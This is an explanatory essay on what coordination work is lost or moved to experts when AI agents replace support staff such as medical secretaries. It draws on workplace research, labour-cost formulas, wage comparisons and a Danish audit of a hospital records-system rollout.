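# Where coordination work goes when AI agents replace support staff

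## What do human intermediaries do that job descriptions leave out?

Most large organisations employ people whose job is to connect the work of others, such as medical secretaries, project coordinators, legal assistants and customer service staff. Writers on office work sometimes call them intermediaries. They support experts whose time costs more than theirs, such as doctors, lawyers and senior engineers. Some employers now replace intermediaries with AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. These employers can easily look up the wages they save, but it is harder to establish what work they lose, because much of what an intermediary does appears in no job description.

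When a doctor in a Danish hospital sees a patient and dictates a note, a medical secretary types it out, adds administrative codes for the type of treatment and the reason for any wait, links the visit to the right course of illness and checks that the time stamps make sense. The registration rules call for a diagnosis at the first consultation, but sometimes the doctor has not recorded one. The secretary then supplies it, drawing on long experience of that department's field of medicine. *Medical Secretaries’ Registration Work in the Data-Driven Healthcare Era* (Knudsen and Bertelsen, 2023) draws this account from nine interviews with secretaries and 27 hours of observing them, in six departments of three hospitals, as well as conversations with a few finance staff and head secretaries.

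Much of the work the researchers observed was correcting records. The electronic health record (EHR), the computer system in which clinicians document care, order tests and exchange messages, timestamps events automatically, but staff often enter their codes afterwards. As a result, a remote consultation can appear to have lasted for hours or even days. Software lists such logical errors, but correcting them takes someone who knows how patients move through the department. In these hospitals, the job went to secretaries, who often had more than ten years' experience. One secretary told the researchers that the timing rules were "like a foreign language" to doctors. The researchers interviewed no doctors, so they heard only the secretaries' side on this point. The account of the secretaries' own work is firmer because it also rests on observation.

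Doctors remain formally responsible for the record and delegate only the practical work to secretaries. Because that work already officially belongs to the doctor, a hospital can remove the secretary without having to decide to reassign it.

### Articulation work

Much of this work is usually called articulation work, a term from the sociologist Anselm Strauss. Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, defined it as "the specifics of putting together tasks, task sequences, task clusters" so that the whole keeps flowing. He distinguished it from the wider "articulation process", which includes everything an organisation does to bring its work together and hold it together, such as finding money and staff, dividing the labour and supervising it. Bowker and Star, in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, put more weight on repair, the work that gets things back on track when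 something unexpected happens. In their example, the host of a talk has forgotten to order a projector, and somebody has to find out whether there is still time to print a handout.

One of Strauss's hospital examples clearly shows the difference between articulation work and the task itself. After certain operations, a patient must breathe deeply and cough up phlegm at regular intervals, or risk a lung infection. This task is simple, and the patient can do much of it alone. But it hurts, so the nurse has to time it for when the pain is not at its worst. The nurse must also explain it before the operation, because afterwards the patient may be too heavily drugged to understand. If the patient still resists, a respiratory therapist may have to come, and the visit has to fit around the pain relief, which may be late because the nurse was busy with someone else. This timing, explaining and rearranging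 is articulation work, and a tally of breathing exercises would leave it out.

Strauss wrote that secretaries on research projects are "unsung" coordinators who do a great deal of implicit articulation work, whereas people appointed to coordinate do it explicitly. He also insisted that everyone at every level does some. A doctor with a secretary therefore already does some articulation work, and removing the secretary changes how much the doctor does, and perhaps what kind.

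In *The clinical work of secretaries*, Holten Møller and Vikkelsø (2012) argue that the term "articulation" undersells what secretaries do, because secretaries also do clinical work, just as clinicians also coordinate. Strauss and three colleagues, in a 1985 book on hospital work, had described articulation as the effort to make many separate pieces of care add up, and treated it as a concern that clinicians share. Holten Møller and Vikkelsø draw on 118 hours of observation and interviews over 13 months in the radiology and medical departments of one mid-sized Danish hospital.

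A secretary there was sorting printed referrals into trays and came across one for a 77-year-old woman who had recently started on a blood thinner. The referring doctor had marked it "planned", meaning the patient could wait, but the free text included the word "acute", along with visible blood in the urine and an INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, above 7.5. The secretary knew the INR was far too high, highlighted "acute" in yellow and looked the patient up. The woman had already come in through the acute care section, so the secretary cancelled the referral and left a comment explaining why. According to the paper, the situation could have been dangerous if the patient had still been at home, and clinicians would have noticed it much later than the secretary did.

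In the same hospital's section for acute medical patients, one secretary collected every patient's scan results, read the latest clinical notes and worked out which doctor had to sign for each result. The section had set up this routine because it had sometimes been unclear who should follow up on a result, which was a serious problem when a scan pointed to cancer. Doctors did look up the scans they had ordered themselves, but a doctor might be on the ward one day and at a conference the next. Each printed result carried the secretary's name, and the secretary was accountable if no doctor had signed it.

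Holten Møller and Vikkelsø chose four episodes to analyse and did not count how often such things happen. Their study establishes that secretaries exercise clinical judgement while doing clerical tasks, but not whether they do so ten times a day or once a month. The harm from losing that judgement depends heavily on how often they use it.

### A profession with a redundancy forecast

In the mid-2000s, as Danish hospitals prepared to bring in electronic records, their owners predicted that the new systems would make up to half of all medical secretaries redundant. Pernille Bertelsen, who studied the secretaries' work at that time, disagreed. In her view, they often act as the organisational "glue" between the professions in a hospital, and doctors and nurses depend on them. Knudsen and Bertelsen (2021) still quote this description, though it doesn't show how many hours of work are involved.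 They trace the secretaries' growing role in supplying health data back to the 1930s, and describe a profession still at risk from electronic records and promises of automation.

*Boundary-Object Trimming* (Bossen, Jensen and Udsen, 2014) examines two hospital departments shortly after a comprehensive electronic health record went live. It draws on 11 hours of observation, three individual interviews, one group interview and a survey with 250 respondents, 31 of them medical secretaries. The paper describes the secretaries' core task as keeping records complete, up to date and correctly coded. Secretaries also controlled who got which information, and they did articulation work. The title refers to their care of the record. A boundary object is something that several groups use for their own purposes, and somebody has to keep it in a state that serves them all.

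The new EHR tied the secretaries' work more closely to that of other staff, and tasks began to move from one profession to another. This is an early sign of displaced work, meaning tasks that an intermediary used to do and someone else now does. But the study is small and covers only the initial upheaval, when any new system causes trouble, so it cannot show whether the shift lasted. A 2016 Danish hospital reform provides a fuller test because secretaries' work did pass to doctors there.

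### Why the work goes unseen

The owners' forecast probably depended partly on what work they could see. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, start from the premise that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People recognize work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished product, and these indicators vary with the setting. Articulation work is hard to see because nothing noticeable happens when it succeeds. Strauss had noticed this in routine surgery. When everything goes to plan, neither staff nor patients complain about coordination, and it may seem to them to run by itself.

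Support work is harder to see from a distance. Martin and Wall, at Xerox, studied the people who found, delivered and corrected paper medical records. In *The Secret Life of Medical Records* (2009), they concluded that the nurses and physicians who used those records every day did not see this work. Scholars of work also knew rather little about how people do it when Suchman (1995), in *Making Work Visible*, argued for ethnography, the close first-hand study of people in their own setting. Bossen and colleagues suspect that gender and power help to explain the neglect of medical secretaries, 98% of whom are women, according to the head of their Danish association. In 2012 they searched Google Scholar for publications since 1990 that contained the word "electronic" and the name of a profession. They found 444,000 results for physicians, 351,000 for nurses and 1,700 for medical secretaries.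 They concede that such a search is rough, but the gap of more than two hundred to one is large enough to allow for considerable error.

Invisible work is easy to cut by accident. Nardi and Engeström (1998) observe in *A Web on the Wind*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, that planners redesign the work they can put in a flow chart and allot no time or staff to the rest. They describe how Apple closed its well-regarded library during budget cuts. When the library's defenders brought in a senior executive for a last look, the executive remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" The remark reflects the assumption that experts can absorb whatever the intermediary did.

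An older automation project shows that a system can work better when its designers understand the work they are automating. At the telephone company US West, managers regarded directory enquiries as routine, and the designers of a partly automated system built it around a standard call. But many callers did not quite know what to ask for, and operators helped them work it out. The researcher Michael Muller and his colleagues studied what operators did and redesigned the exchange between machine and operator to take account of the work the first version had left out. Nardi and Engeström report that customers and operators accepted the second version more readily, and that each enquiry took less time.

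Workers may have good reasons to keep some of their work out of sight. Telephone companies that thought they understood the operators' job scripted it second by second. Star and Strauss worried that smart badges and similar devices would let employers monitor even creative work. Libby Bishop, writing in the same journal issue, pointed out that people need some freedom from having to account for what they do, so that they can smooth over feelings or shift a schedule to help a colleague. A secretary who writes down every repair gives the employer a way to time those repairs and, now, a specification for software that might replace the secretary. Anyone who wants to measure such work has to allow for workers who would rather not disclose it.

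### When an AI agent holds the post

Suppose an AI agent had been sorting the referrals that morning. A current model may well notice that the free text contradicts the box marked "planned". If the agent does not have permission to cancel or upgrade a referral on its own, the case becomes an exception, which is a case that a person must finish because the agent is unable or not permitted to. Passing the case to a person is called an escalation. The secretary had settled the matter alone. With the secretary's post gone, the escalation goes to a remaining staff member who can judge a clotting value, most likely a nurse or a doctor.

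The agent might also file the referral as "planned" and flag nothing. There is then no exception, and the mistake stands until someone checks the agent's work. Strauss treated supervision as a process that lies over the rest, in which someone with the authority and responsibility monitors the work, assesses it and corrects it if necessary. Supervision of AI agents is limited by oversight capacity, which is how much AI work people can check well enough and soon enough to catch and correct errors. Timing matters because clinicians would have found the problem with the referral eventually, and the secretary's whole contribution was finding it earlier.

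Even cases that run smoothly take some human effort to set up. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, applies the idea of articulation work to people's use of generative AI and divides it into two kinds. Mundane articulation means spelling out what a colleague would take for granted, such as that the slides should follow the institution's template or that "article" means an academic article. Productive articulation helps people rethink the task, as when someone explains a problem to a coworker and sees the answer halfway through. Larsen-Ledet argues that AI will become a real asset at work only if it spares people mundane articulation and leaves them room for productive articulation.

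This is a conceptual proposal without new data, and it leaves open whether the two are separate categories or the ends of a scale. It also deals with people prompting a tool, which is quite different from an agent filling a post. Still, it identifies mundane knowledge that the Danish secretaries had and a newly installed agent lacks. A secretary who has spent ten years in a department no longer needs to be told these things. Somebody has to tell the agent, or give it access to records from which it can work them out, and the person who knows them best may be the expert it serves. An agent with good access should need to be told less over time, so this part of the burden could shrink.

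Two claims need testing. The first is that when AI agents replace intermediaries, much of the intermediaries' unlisted work moves to experts. This would be wrong if the agents absorb that work, if lower-paid staff pick it up, or if much of it never needed doing. The second is that experts who take on this work become less able to oversee the agents. Even if the first claim holds, the second could be wrong, because the extra load might be too small to matter, or handling unusual cases might keep experts familiar enough with the work to recognise errors.

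## Where can the work go, and when does removing staff cost more than it saves?

When an employer removes a secretary's post, each hour of the secretary's work can have one of five outcomes. It may no longer be needed, it may be done by an AI agent, an expert, or a client or another department, or it may go undone. A single post can easily include all five. An employer who hears that an agent will handle 80% of the cases therefore knows little about how many hours of work will remain or who will do them.

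The Danish secretaries' jobs offer an example of each. Sorting printed referrals into trays becomes unnecessary when referrals no longer arrive on paper. An agent can check referrals for signs of urgency. The doctor has to supply a missing diagnosis if the hospital doesn't let the agent choose one. The finance department might end up dealing with faulty time stamps. And if nobody works out which doctor must sign for a scan, the result may sit unread. To the employer, this undone work looks the same as work that nobody needed, at least until a patient is harmed.

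Work that passes to clients is easy to miss because the employer doesn't pay for it. Glazer, in *Women as Amateur Nurses and Medical Care Providers*, describes this "work transfer" in American health care. After the federal government changed how it paid for care, hospitals and nursing homes discharged sicker patients than before, and women in the patients' families nursed them at home without pay. Glazer's book on the same theme also covers shops, where self-service gave customers part of the sales clerk's job. Similarly, a patient who has to fill in forms for an AI agent and correct its mistakes is doing part of a secretary's job.

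Economic theory gives a reason to expect many exceptions to reach experts. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), workers attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". An AI agent can fill either role, and as a worker it would pass its hardest problems up to a person. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) also treats senior experts mainly as handlers of exceptions. In one version of its model, experts also spend time validating each AI answer and correcting some of them. The longer this takes, the more knowledge it pays the firm to keep among its frontline workers.

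The 2023 model ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, but medical secretaries and doctors know different things. When a case about registration rules goes up to a doctor, the doctor probably knows less about it than the secretary did and will take longer.

### Work that the agent creates

An agent also creates work that nobody had to do before. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop supervising each step, verification moves to other points in the process. Before the agent starts, somebody has to decide what it may do and which actions need a person's approval. While it runs, somebody may have to watch for trouble and step in. Afterwards, people check the results and repair any damage. If a client disputes a decision, somebody has to find the evidence and hear the complaint. Whenever the rules, the connected software or the AI model changes,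 somebody has to adjust the agent's instructions and test it again.

Public documents reveal little about the later parts of this work. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical manuals and similar sources on AI agents. Forty clearly described how agents connect to tools, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one how to challenge such an action. They picked sources rich in technical detail, and organisations may have procedures that they don't publish. Still, an employer who uses such documents to estimate staffing will learn much more about what an agent can do than about who corrects its mistakes.

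Software developers already describe this kind of work. In the survey behind *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 12.4% of all responses were about new work that came with using AI, such as directing agents, deciding when their output was finished, and building tools and assembling background information for them. One respondent was building a tool to split AI-generated changes into smaller pieces, because people could now produce a single change that touched 90 files.

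Some of this work becomes permanent. Fox and colleagues (2023), whose fieldwork is summarised in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), studied two sites where people handle waste. They used "patchwork" for the calibration, troubleshooting and repair that workers do to close the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does, and they saw temporary fixes become lasting arrangements. An employer who budgets for this work only in the first months will therefore probably budget too little.

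Checking is the easiest of these tasks to skip, and skipping it can look efficient. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst seems far more productive, but has left the two errors for somebody else to find and deal with.

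People who check an agent's work can lose the time they hoped to save. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that workers who used AI to automate whole tasks were 17.7% slower than workers without it, because they switched from building things to reviewing and debugging the AI's work. Workers who kept doing the task themselves and used AI for help along the way were 24.3% faster. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the size of the slowdown is probably out of date. But an employer who replaces a secretary with an agent is still choosing to have AI do whole tasks and a person review them.

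### The labour account

To add all this up, an organisation needs a labour account, a count of all the human hours needed for the same output before and after a change, whoever works them. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, sets one out for the reviews that companies carry out before they buy software or connect computer systems, but the arithmetic fits any stream of cases. Canale separates exceptions, which people handle, from routine cases, which the agent handles with some human review. The ratio of human hours after the change to human hours before it is then:

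(φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b_A) / (1 + b_H)

A ratio of 0.4 means the same output takes 40% of the human hours it used to. A hospital's referrals can illustrate the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of the original case hours that went on what are now exceptions | Referrals with contradictory or missing information |
| η | Effort multiplier: human time on an exception now, divided by the time the same kind of case took before | A doctor reading up on a matter the secretary already knew |
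| μ | Human time still spent on routine cases, as a share of what they took before | Spot checks on referrals the agent has sorted |
| r | Extra correction per case, divided by the original average time per case | Rebooking a patient whom the agent sent to the wrong clinic |
| b_A | Recurring human upkeep after the change, divided by the original case hours | Rewriting the agent's instructions when the rules change |
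| b_H | The same for upkeep before the change | Keeping the old sorting guidelines up to date |

Canale reports the initial installation separately, as a one-off cost. The account covers all other costs, including the hours of suppliers and other departments, because work still takes time when it moves to another team's budget. By the same reasoning, it should include the hours of patients and their families, even though their time is unpaid.

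The formula uses the exceptions' share of the hours, which can differ greatly from their share of the cases. In Canale's example, people keep 20% of the cases, but these used to take twice the average time, so they accounted for 40% of the original hours. If ten cases took ten hours in all, the two exceptions took two hours each and the other eight took 45 minutes each. An agent that takes the eight short cases removes six hours at most. If the two long ones now need 50% more effort, perhaps because somebody has to reconstruct what the agent already tried, they take six hours, or 60% of the original total. The agent then handles 80% of the cases but reduces human hours by only 40%, not counting the time people spend checking its work.

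This is a selection effect, which Canale writes in general form as φ = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h₀. Here φ is the share of the original hours that people keep, q is the share of cases they keep, T is the time a case used to take, e(T) is the chance that a case of that length goes to a person, and h₀ is the average of T. When longer cases are more likely to go to people, the covariance is positive, so people keep a larger share of the hours than of the cases.

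Conversely, people may keep many of the cases but few of the hours. For example, a hospital might require a doctor's signature on two-minute forms while an agent handles the long, tedious ones. An employer can calculate φ from past records of how long cases took, but can measure η only once the agent is running and people are handling real exceptions.

Success rates can also mislead because they depend on what counts as a case. Canale tested three AI models on 300 invented projects, each requiring five or six reviews. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, met every requirement in 95% of the reviews but in only 77% of the complete projects, because one failed review fails the whole project. All of its decisions were correct, and every failure was in how it quoted its evidence. An organisation with looser rules about quoting evidence would therefore send far fewer cases back to people,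 even with the same model.

### Four outcomes from the same division of cases

Canale applies the account to an imaginary workforce of 140 full-time posts, spread over nine kinds of review, and calculates how many posts the work would need under four sets of assumptions. In all four, the agent takes the same cases. People keep 23% of all cases, weighted by workload, and these account for 47% of the original hours.

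| Effort multiplier (η) | Human review of a routine case, as a share of the average case | Correction per case | Monthly upkeep per kind of review | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | None | None | 43.52 |
| 1 | 10% | None | 120 hours | 85.32 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 hours | 120 hours | 89.07 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 2 hours | 240 hours | 168.92 |

Most of the difference comes from the exceptions. Between the first row and the second, the effort on each exception doubles, which adds about 33 posts, while upkeep adds nine. In the last row, exceptions alone need about 98 posts, and checking, upkeep and correction push the total well above the original 140. Canale predicts that companies will cut this kind of work by at least 80% by 2033, but none of the four scenarios reaches that figure. To reach it, even with no checking, correction or upkeep, people would have to deal with each exception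 in less than 43% of the time it used to take.

Canale invented these parameters and presents the results as illustrations. The formula is arithmetic that holds for any organisation that measures the terms consistently, so it cannot predict what agents will do. It does show that knowing an agent's share of the cases isn't enough to tell whether the total amount of human work goes up or down.

Upkeep matters most where cases are few. In a second invented example, two kinds of review run on the same system, and each needs 66 hours of upkeep a month. The common kind comes up 95 times a month, and its human hours fall to 36% of their former level. The rarer kind comes up five times a month and produces more exceptions, and its hours rise to 145%. Total hours for the two fall to 41%, so a manager who looked only at the total would miss that the rarer kind now takes more work. A small hospital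 department with unusual patients could easily see the same increase.

Reducing the hours of work doesn't reduce the number of posts in proportion. If an agent removes 60% of the work of a department's only secretary, 40% of a job remains. The department can keep a part-time secretary, share one with its neighbours, or abolish the post and leave the remaining work to the other staff.

The account leaves out work that goes undone. An error that nobody finds takes no time to correct, so it makes the ratio look better. Canale therefore asks that the quality of the output stay the same before anyone compares hours. Lijo suggests weighing time saved against errors by dividing the minutes a tool saves per task by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth having only if an error takes less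 than 600 minutes to correct.

Lijo applied this to an experiment in which consultants used the AI model GPT-4 on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly. The consultants were faster but more often wrong, and the tool was worth using only if a wrong answer took up less than about 48 minutes of their time. Measuring errors in lost time works for a wrong figure in a slide deck, but much less well for a patient who is at home with a dangerous clotting value while the referral sits in the wrong tray.

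### Fewer hours at a higher wage

Canale counts hours but not what they cost. Fewer hours can cost more if the people working them are paid more. Suppose a secretary handles 100 cases that take an hour each and costs the employer $35 an hour, or $3,500 in all. An agent then handles 80 of the cases, and the other 20 go to an expert who costs $150 an hour and needs two hours for each, or 40 hours in all. The expert also spends five minutes checking each of the agent's 80 cases, which adds nearly seven hours. Human hours have fallen from 100 to about 47, but they now cost $7,000, twice as much as before.

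The bill would still be $7,000 if the expert were as fast as the secretary, as long as the 100 cases had averaged an hour each and the 20 hard ones had always taken two hours each.

Suppose the secretary works H hours at a cost of w an hour, and experts would do all the remaining work in ρH hours at a cost of W an hour. Replacing the secretary saves money only if ρHW is less than Hw, that is, if the hours ratio ρ is below the wage ratio w/W. Here the hours ratio is 0.47 and the wage ratio is 35/150, or about 0.23, so the change loses money. If checking took the same time, the employer would save money only if the expert finished each exception in under 50 minutes. If exceptions still took two hours each, the agent would have to complete at least 93 of the 100 cases.

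Both hourly rates are realistic for the United States. Private employers there paid an average of $36.42 an hour in wages and benefits for office and administrative support staff in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Medical secretaries probably cost slightly less, as O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-6013.00* lists their typical wage at $22.08 an hour before benefits. In its wage survey for May 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that physicians earned an average of $133.30 an hour and lawyers $89.35, also before benefits. Once benefits are included, $150 an hour is probably low for a doctor and somewhat high for a lawyer.

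The result also depends on experts doing all the remaining work. Registered nurses cost American employers $77.32 an hour with benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the same 47 hours would cost about $3,600 at their rate, close to break-even. If the employer kept a secretary to do the work, those hours would cost about $1,630. With the same agent and the same cases, the bill can therefore double or fall by more than half, depending on who does the remaining work. If secretaries and experts share it, the saving disappears once experts do more than about 35% of the hours.

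The agent's own cost lowers the break-even point only slightly in this example. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* put the cost of a task at $0.94 to $2.39 for an agent and $24.79 for a person. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost over $3 per customer-service case resolved, more than many offshore workers cost. Even at $3 a case, the agent would add only $300 across the 100 cases, lowering the break-even ratio from 0.23 to 0.21. The agent's price matters much more in a call centre, where a person may settle a case in a few minutes for a few dollars.

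The extra $3,500 may never show up in the accounts, because a salaried doctor earns the same that month even after spending 47 hours on cases that a secretary used to handle. Instead, the doctor sees fewer patients or spends evenings at the computer. The figure of $150 an hour overstates the loss if the doctor had time to spare, and may well understate it if patients are waiting.

### What better agents and faster experts would change

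This analysis may look too pessimistic in a few years, because a better agent can reduce every term that counts against it. It finishes more cases, so φ falls. When it passes a case to a person, it can attach the relevant documents and explain what is unclear, so the person may need less time than the secretary did. Canale's most favourable scenario, with an effort multiplier of 0.5, assumes something like this. A better agent also makes fewer errors for people to repair, and an organisation that uses it for many kinds of work can spread the upkeep over more cases.

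Checking is harder to reduce. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals on realistic work tasks, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review one AI output. According to Lijo, the professionals took 404 minutes to do such a task themselves. If an expert reviews every output at that pace, the hours ratio cannot fall below 0.27, even with a perfect model, and that is already above the wage ratio of 0.23. But these were substantial professional tasks, and checking a referral or an appointment should take only a few minutes.

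The big saving comes when people can safely stop checking everything. Lijo calculates that checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above κ / (c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, c is the time lost to an error that nobody catches, and R is the time needed to repair one that somebody does, all in minutes. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent is below it, an organisation would have to check about 350 of its outputs in a row and find no errors.

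That is achievable for common tasks. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI model made no errors in 140 short financial briefs, and a second model that checked every line of 20 of them found nothing to correct. A busy hospital department could collect 350 ordinary referrals fairly quickly, but it would need far longer to collect 350 unusual ones, where errors are more likely and perhaps more dangerous.

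Experts may also resolve some cases faster than the people they replace. Two studies of doctors and lower-paid clinicians show how speed and pay trade off. *Physician associates and GPs in primary care* (Drennan, Halter and colleagues, 2015) compared same-day consultations by family doctors in England with those by physician associates, who have less training. Adjusted for differences between their patients, consultations took doctors 11.2 minutes and associates 17.0, an hours ratio of 0.66. But an associate's minute cost £1.67 against £3.08 for a doctor's, a wage ratio of 0.54, so the doctor still cost more per consultation, at £34.36 against £28.14. Including the time doctors spent supervising associates would narrow the gap, but the study had no data on it.

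*The impact of substituting general practitioners with nurse practitioners on resource use* reports that doctors in Dutch out-of-hours care cost slightly less per consultation than nurse practitioners (€25.67 against €27.28). Doctors saw 3.0 patients an hour and nurse practitioners 2.3, or 77% as many. These figures imply that nurse practitioners' hourly pay was about 81% of doctors', close enough that the doctors' modest speed advantage outweighed their higher pay.

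The pay gap between doctors and secretaries is much wider. At $150 for a doctor and $35 for a secretary, the doctor has to be more than four times as fast to save money, whereas the English doctors were about one and a half times as fast as the associates. A doctor who has just seen a patient could plausibly be four times as fast at supplying a missing diagnosis, which takes the doctor seconds but which a secretary has to infer from the notes. That is much less likely for the time stamps, because it is the secretary who knows the rules. A hospital could therefore save money by sending its doctors the missing diagnoses, but lose those savings if it also sends them the time stamps.

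## What happened when earlier computer systems took over support work?

Employers were replacing secretaries with software decades before AI agents existed. In 1985 Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began a series of twenty case studies in departments of five large American corporations to find out whether new office computers paid for themselves. He measured how much work people did and how much skill each task needed. Managers and professionals spent a large part of their time on tasks that lower-paid staff could have done. Cal Newport describes two of the cases in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. Senior staff in a marketing department spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations, and corporate bankers at a large commercial bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

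Sassone published the results in 1992 and estimated that a typical office could save over 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing fewer professionals and more support staff. A simplified version of the marketing department shows where the saving comes from. If ten professionals each spend one day in five making charts, their chart-making adds up to two full-time jobs. Eight professionals and two assistants could do the same work, and if an assistant is paid half as much as a professional, the payroll falls by 10%.

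Sassone got his figure by comparing a typical department with one where skilled staff mostly did skilled work. A comparison at one point in time cannot show that losing secretaries caused the difference, because the second department may also have had better managers or simpler work. The saving also depends on the company employing fewer professionals afterwards. If it keeps all ten, its payroll goes up, though it may get more marketing done. Computers were only part of Sassone's explanation. The Christian Science Monitor's *ARE MANAGERS MANAGING?* (1990), a short news item on his study of 1,563 employees, reports that he also blamed cycles of boom and bust, which cost support staff their jobs.

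### Doctors take over the recording

A Danish hospital reform comes closer to a before-and-after test. In December 2013 the Capital Region, which runs the hospitals in and around Copenhagen, and neighbouring Region Zealand ordered a shared EHR from Epic. They called it Sundhedsplatformen, "the Health Platform". At about DKK 2.8 billion (over $400 million), it was the largest IT investment Danish health care had ever made. Herlev and Gentofte Hospital started using it in May 2016. The Capital Region's other hospitals were using it by May 2017, and Region Zealand's hospitals started in November 2017.

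Until then, secretaries had usually typed up the doctors' dictated notes and added many of the codes that hospitals must send to the National Patient Register, the state's central record of hospital contacts. With the new platform, doctors had to enter the information themselves, during treatment or immediately afterwards, and choose the right codes. The Capital Region wanted structured, up-to-date data, and it also considered dictation a heavy burden on the secretaries' time.

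The reform shows what happens when an employer deliberately gives support work to experts without first finding out how long it takes them. The platform gave doctors a screen on which to do the coding that secretaries had done, but it did none of the coding itself. An AI agent could do at least some of it, so the reform doesn't show how much support work an agent would leave for experts.

### What the region counted

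In *Beretning om Sundhedsplatformen* (2018), the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, examined how the Capital Region had prepared for the launch. It reported that the region expected more efficient working to bring gains of DKK 5.7 to 9.0 billion between 2016 and 2029, about 86% of all the financial gains in its business case. The auditors found no calculations behind these figures.

The move of work from secretaries to doctors was one example. The old dictation system had logged how long doctors spent dictating, so the region could count those minutes as saved, but it never estimated how long doctors would spend typing and coding instead. If a doctor used to dictate for three minutes and now types for six, this method records a saving of three minutes when the doctor has lost three. The region also didn't measure how doctors and secretaries worked before the change, so nobody could calculate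 the true figure later.

The region had set 26 targets for tracking the gains, but only six had a baseline. For the other 20, it either had no systematic earlier figures or was measuring functions that the old systems lacked. It stopped tracking all the targets in May 2017 because the platform did not supply enough valid data. In April 2015, more than a year before the launch, an outside risk analysis had warned in a draft report that the region needed to analyse its working processes if it wanted to measure any progress. The region told the auditors that it had later decided not to take the draft any further, but it could not document the decision.

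In its defence, the region said that hospitals have many different working processes and that measuring them all would be extremely complex. The auditors agreed that complete measurements are hard to make, but thought the region should have been able to document its assumptions and update them. It would also have helped to have observers time a few dozen doctors in two or three clinics before and after the launch, at a trivial cost compared with the platform's.

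### A three-week dip

The region expected Herlev and Gentofte Hospital to treat half its usual number of planned patients for two weeks after the launch, three-quarters in the third week, and the usual number after that. It based this forecast on a Dutch hospital that had introduced the same system in 2013–14. Yet Herlev and Gentofte noted in a memo that the Dutch hospital had needed about a year to return to normal operation. The region replied that the year was how long doctors took to get used to the system. It also told the auditors that its managers had kept to the optimistic forecast to keep up the pressure on the organisation.

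In November 2017, 18 months after the first launch, the region judged that several of its hospitals were still treating fewer patients than before. To keep within waiting-time limits, hospitals had extended their opening hours, brought in extra staff, and postponed check-ups and less urgent treatment. Rigsrevisionen (2018) wrote in the English extract of its audit that the region had launched the platform "without having a clear picture of how it would affect hospital activity".

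The size of the drop is harder to establish because the activity figures depend on codes that doctors were struggling to enter. Outpatient activity reported to the National Patient Register fell by about 34% at Herlev and Gentofte and 37% at Rigshospitalet–Glostrup immediately after each launch. Across the region's hospitals it then seemed to settle at 5–10% below the old level, whereas reported inpatient activity at several hospitals recovered fully. Part of the reported fall was real and part consisted of treatments that nobody had recorded correctly, but the auditors could not separate the two. Rigshospitalet–Glostrup resorted to tracking its use of bed linen and medicines to get an idea of how many patients it was treating.

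The initial fall was no larger than the region had planned for. The lasting gap is more informative, and it appeared in outpatient care, where record-keeping is probably the greatest burden. An outpatient visit may last 20 minutes and still needs its own note and codes, so a few extra minutes of typing take up a much larger share of it than of a hospital stay.

Even so, the new division of labour cannot account for the whole decline, because the software was unfinished and secretaries would have struggled with it too. The last technical test ended the day before the launch. Another, completed three days before, had found 20 errors in the two most serious categories, and the region approved the result anyway. The region put off checking the system against the contract's requirements until October 2016, and that check found 196 shortcomings. Staff had trained on a version that differed considerably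 from the one they used. When the region later surveyed users, only one of the 149 who answered felt the training had prepared them sufficiently, against a target of 80%.

The decline forced the region to pay back DKK 53.7 million of its activity-based state funding for 2017. The region also expected to lose up to DKK 230 million in income because its hospitals had treated fewer patients from other regions. By comparison, the first savings it later budgeted from the platform, mostly from cutting secretaries, were about DKK 100 million. The losses include the effects of faulty software and poor training, so not all of them should be counted against the savings on secretaries' wages. Still, they show that a modest fall in the number of patients can quickly cancel out a large saving on support staff.

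### Losing track of waiting times

Danish rules set maximum waiting times for patients with certain life-threatening heart diseases and cancers. The platform was supposed to produce reports that let hospitals monitor these waits, but the supplier was late and the reports were not ready at launch. When hospitals did get the reports, the entries behind them were often missing or wrong.

After a case reached the press in 2017, the region went through patient records in the relevant departments. It found 40 cases from April and May in which patients at three hospitals had not received treatment within the maximum time. Rigshospitalet said the platform's poor reports were part of the reason the hospital lacked an overview. In September 2017 the region shut off about 350 of the reports, including those on maximum waiting times, because they were not valid under Danish conditions. Hospitals went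 back to monitoring these patients with whiteboards, paper lists and calendars, and were still doing so in early 2018.

The supplier's delays explain some of this, but the faulty entries have more to do with who was making them. The region had given staff little training in recording because it had not expected recording to be so difficult, and it never separately tested whether the new users could do it. Both omissions make sense if the planners saw coding as typing and overlooked what the secretaries knew about the rules.

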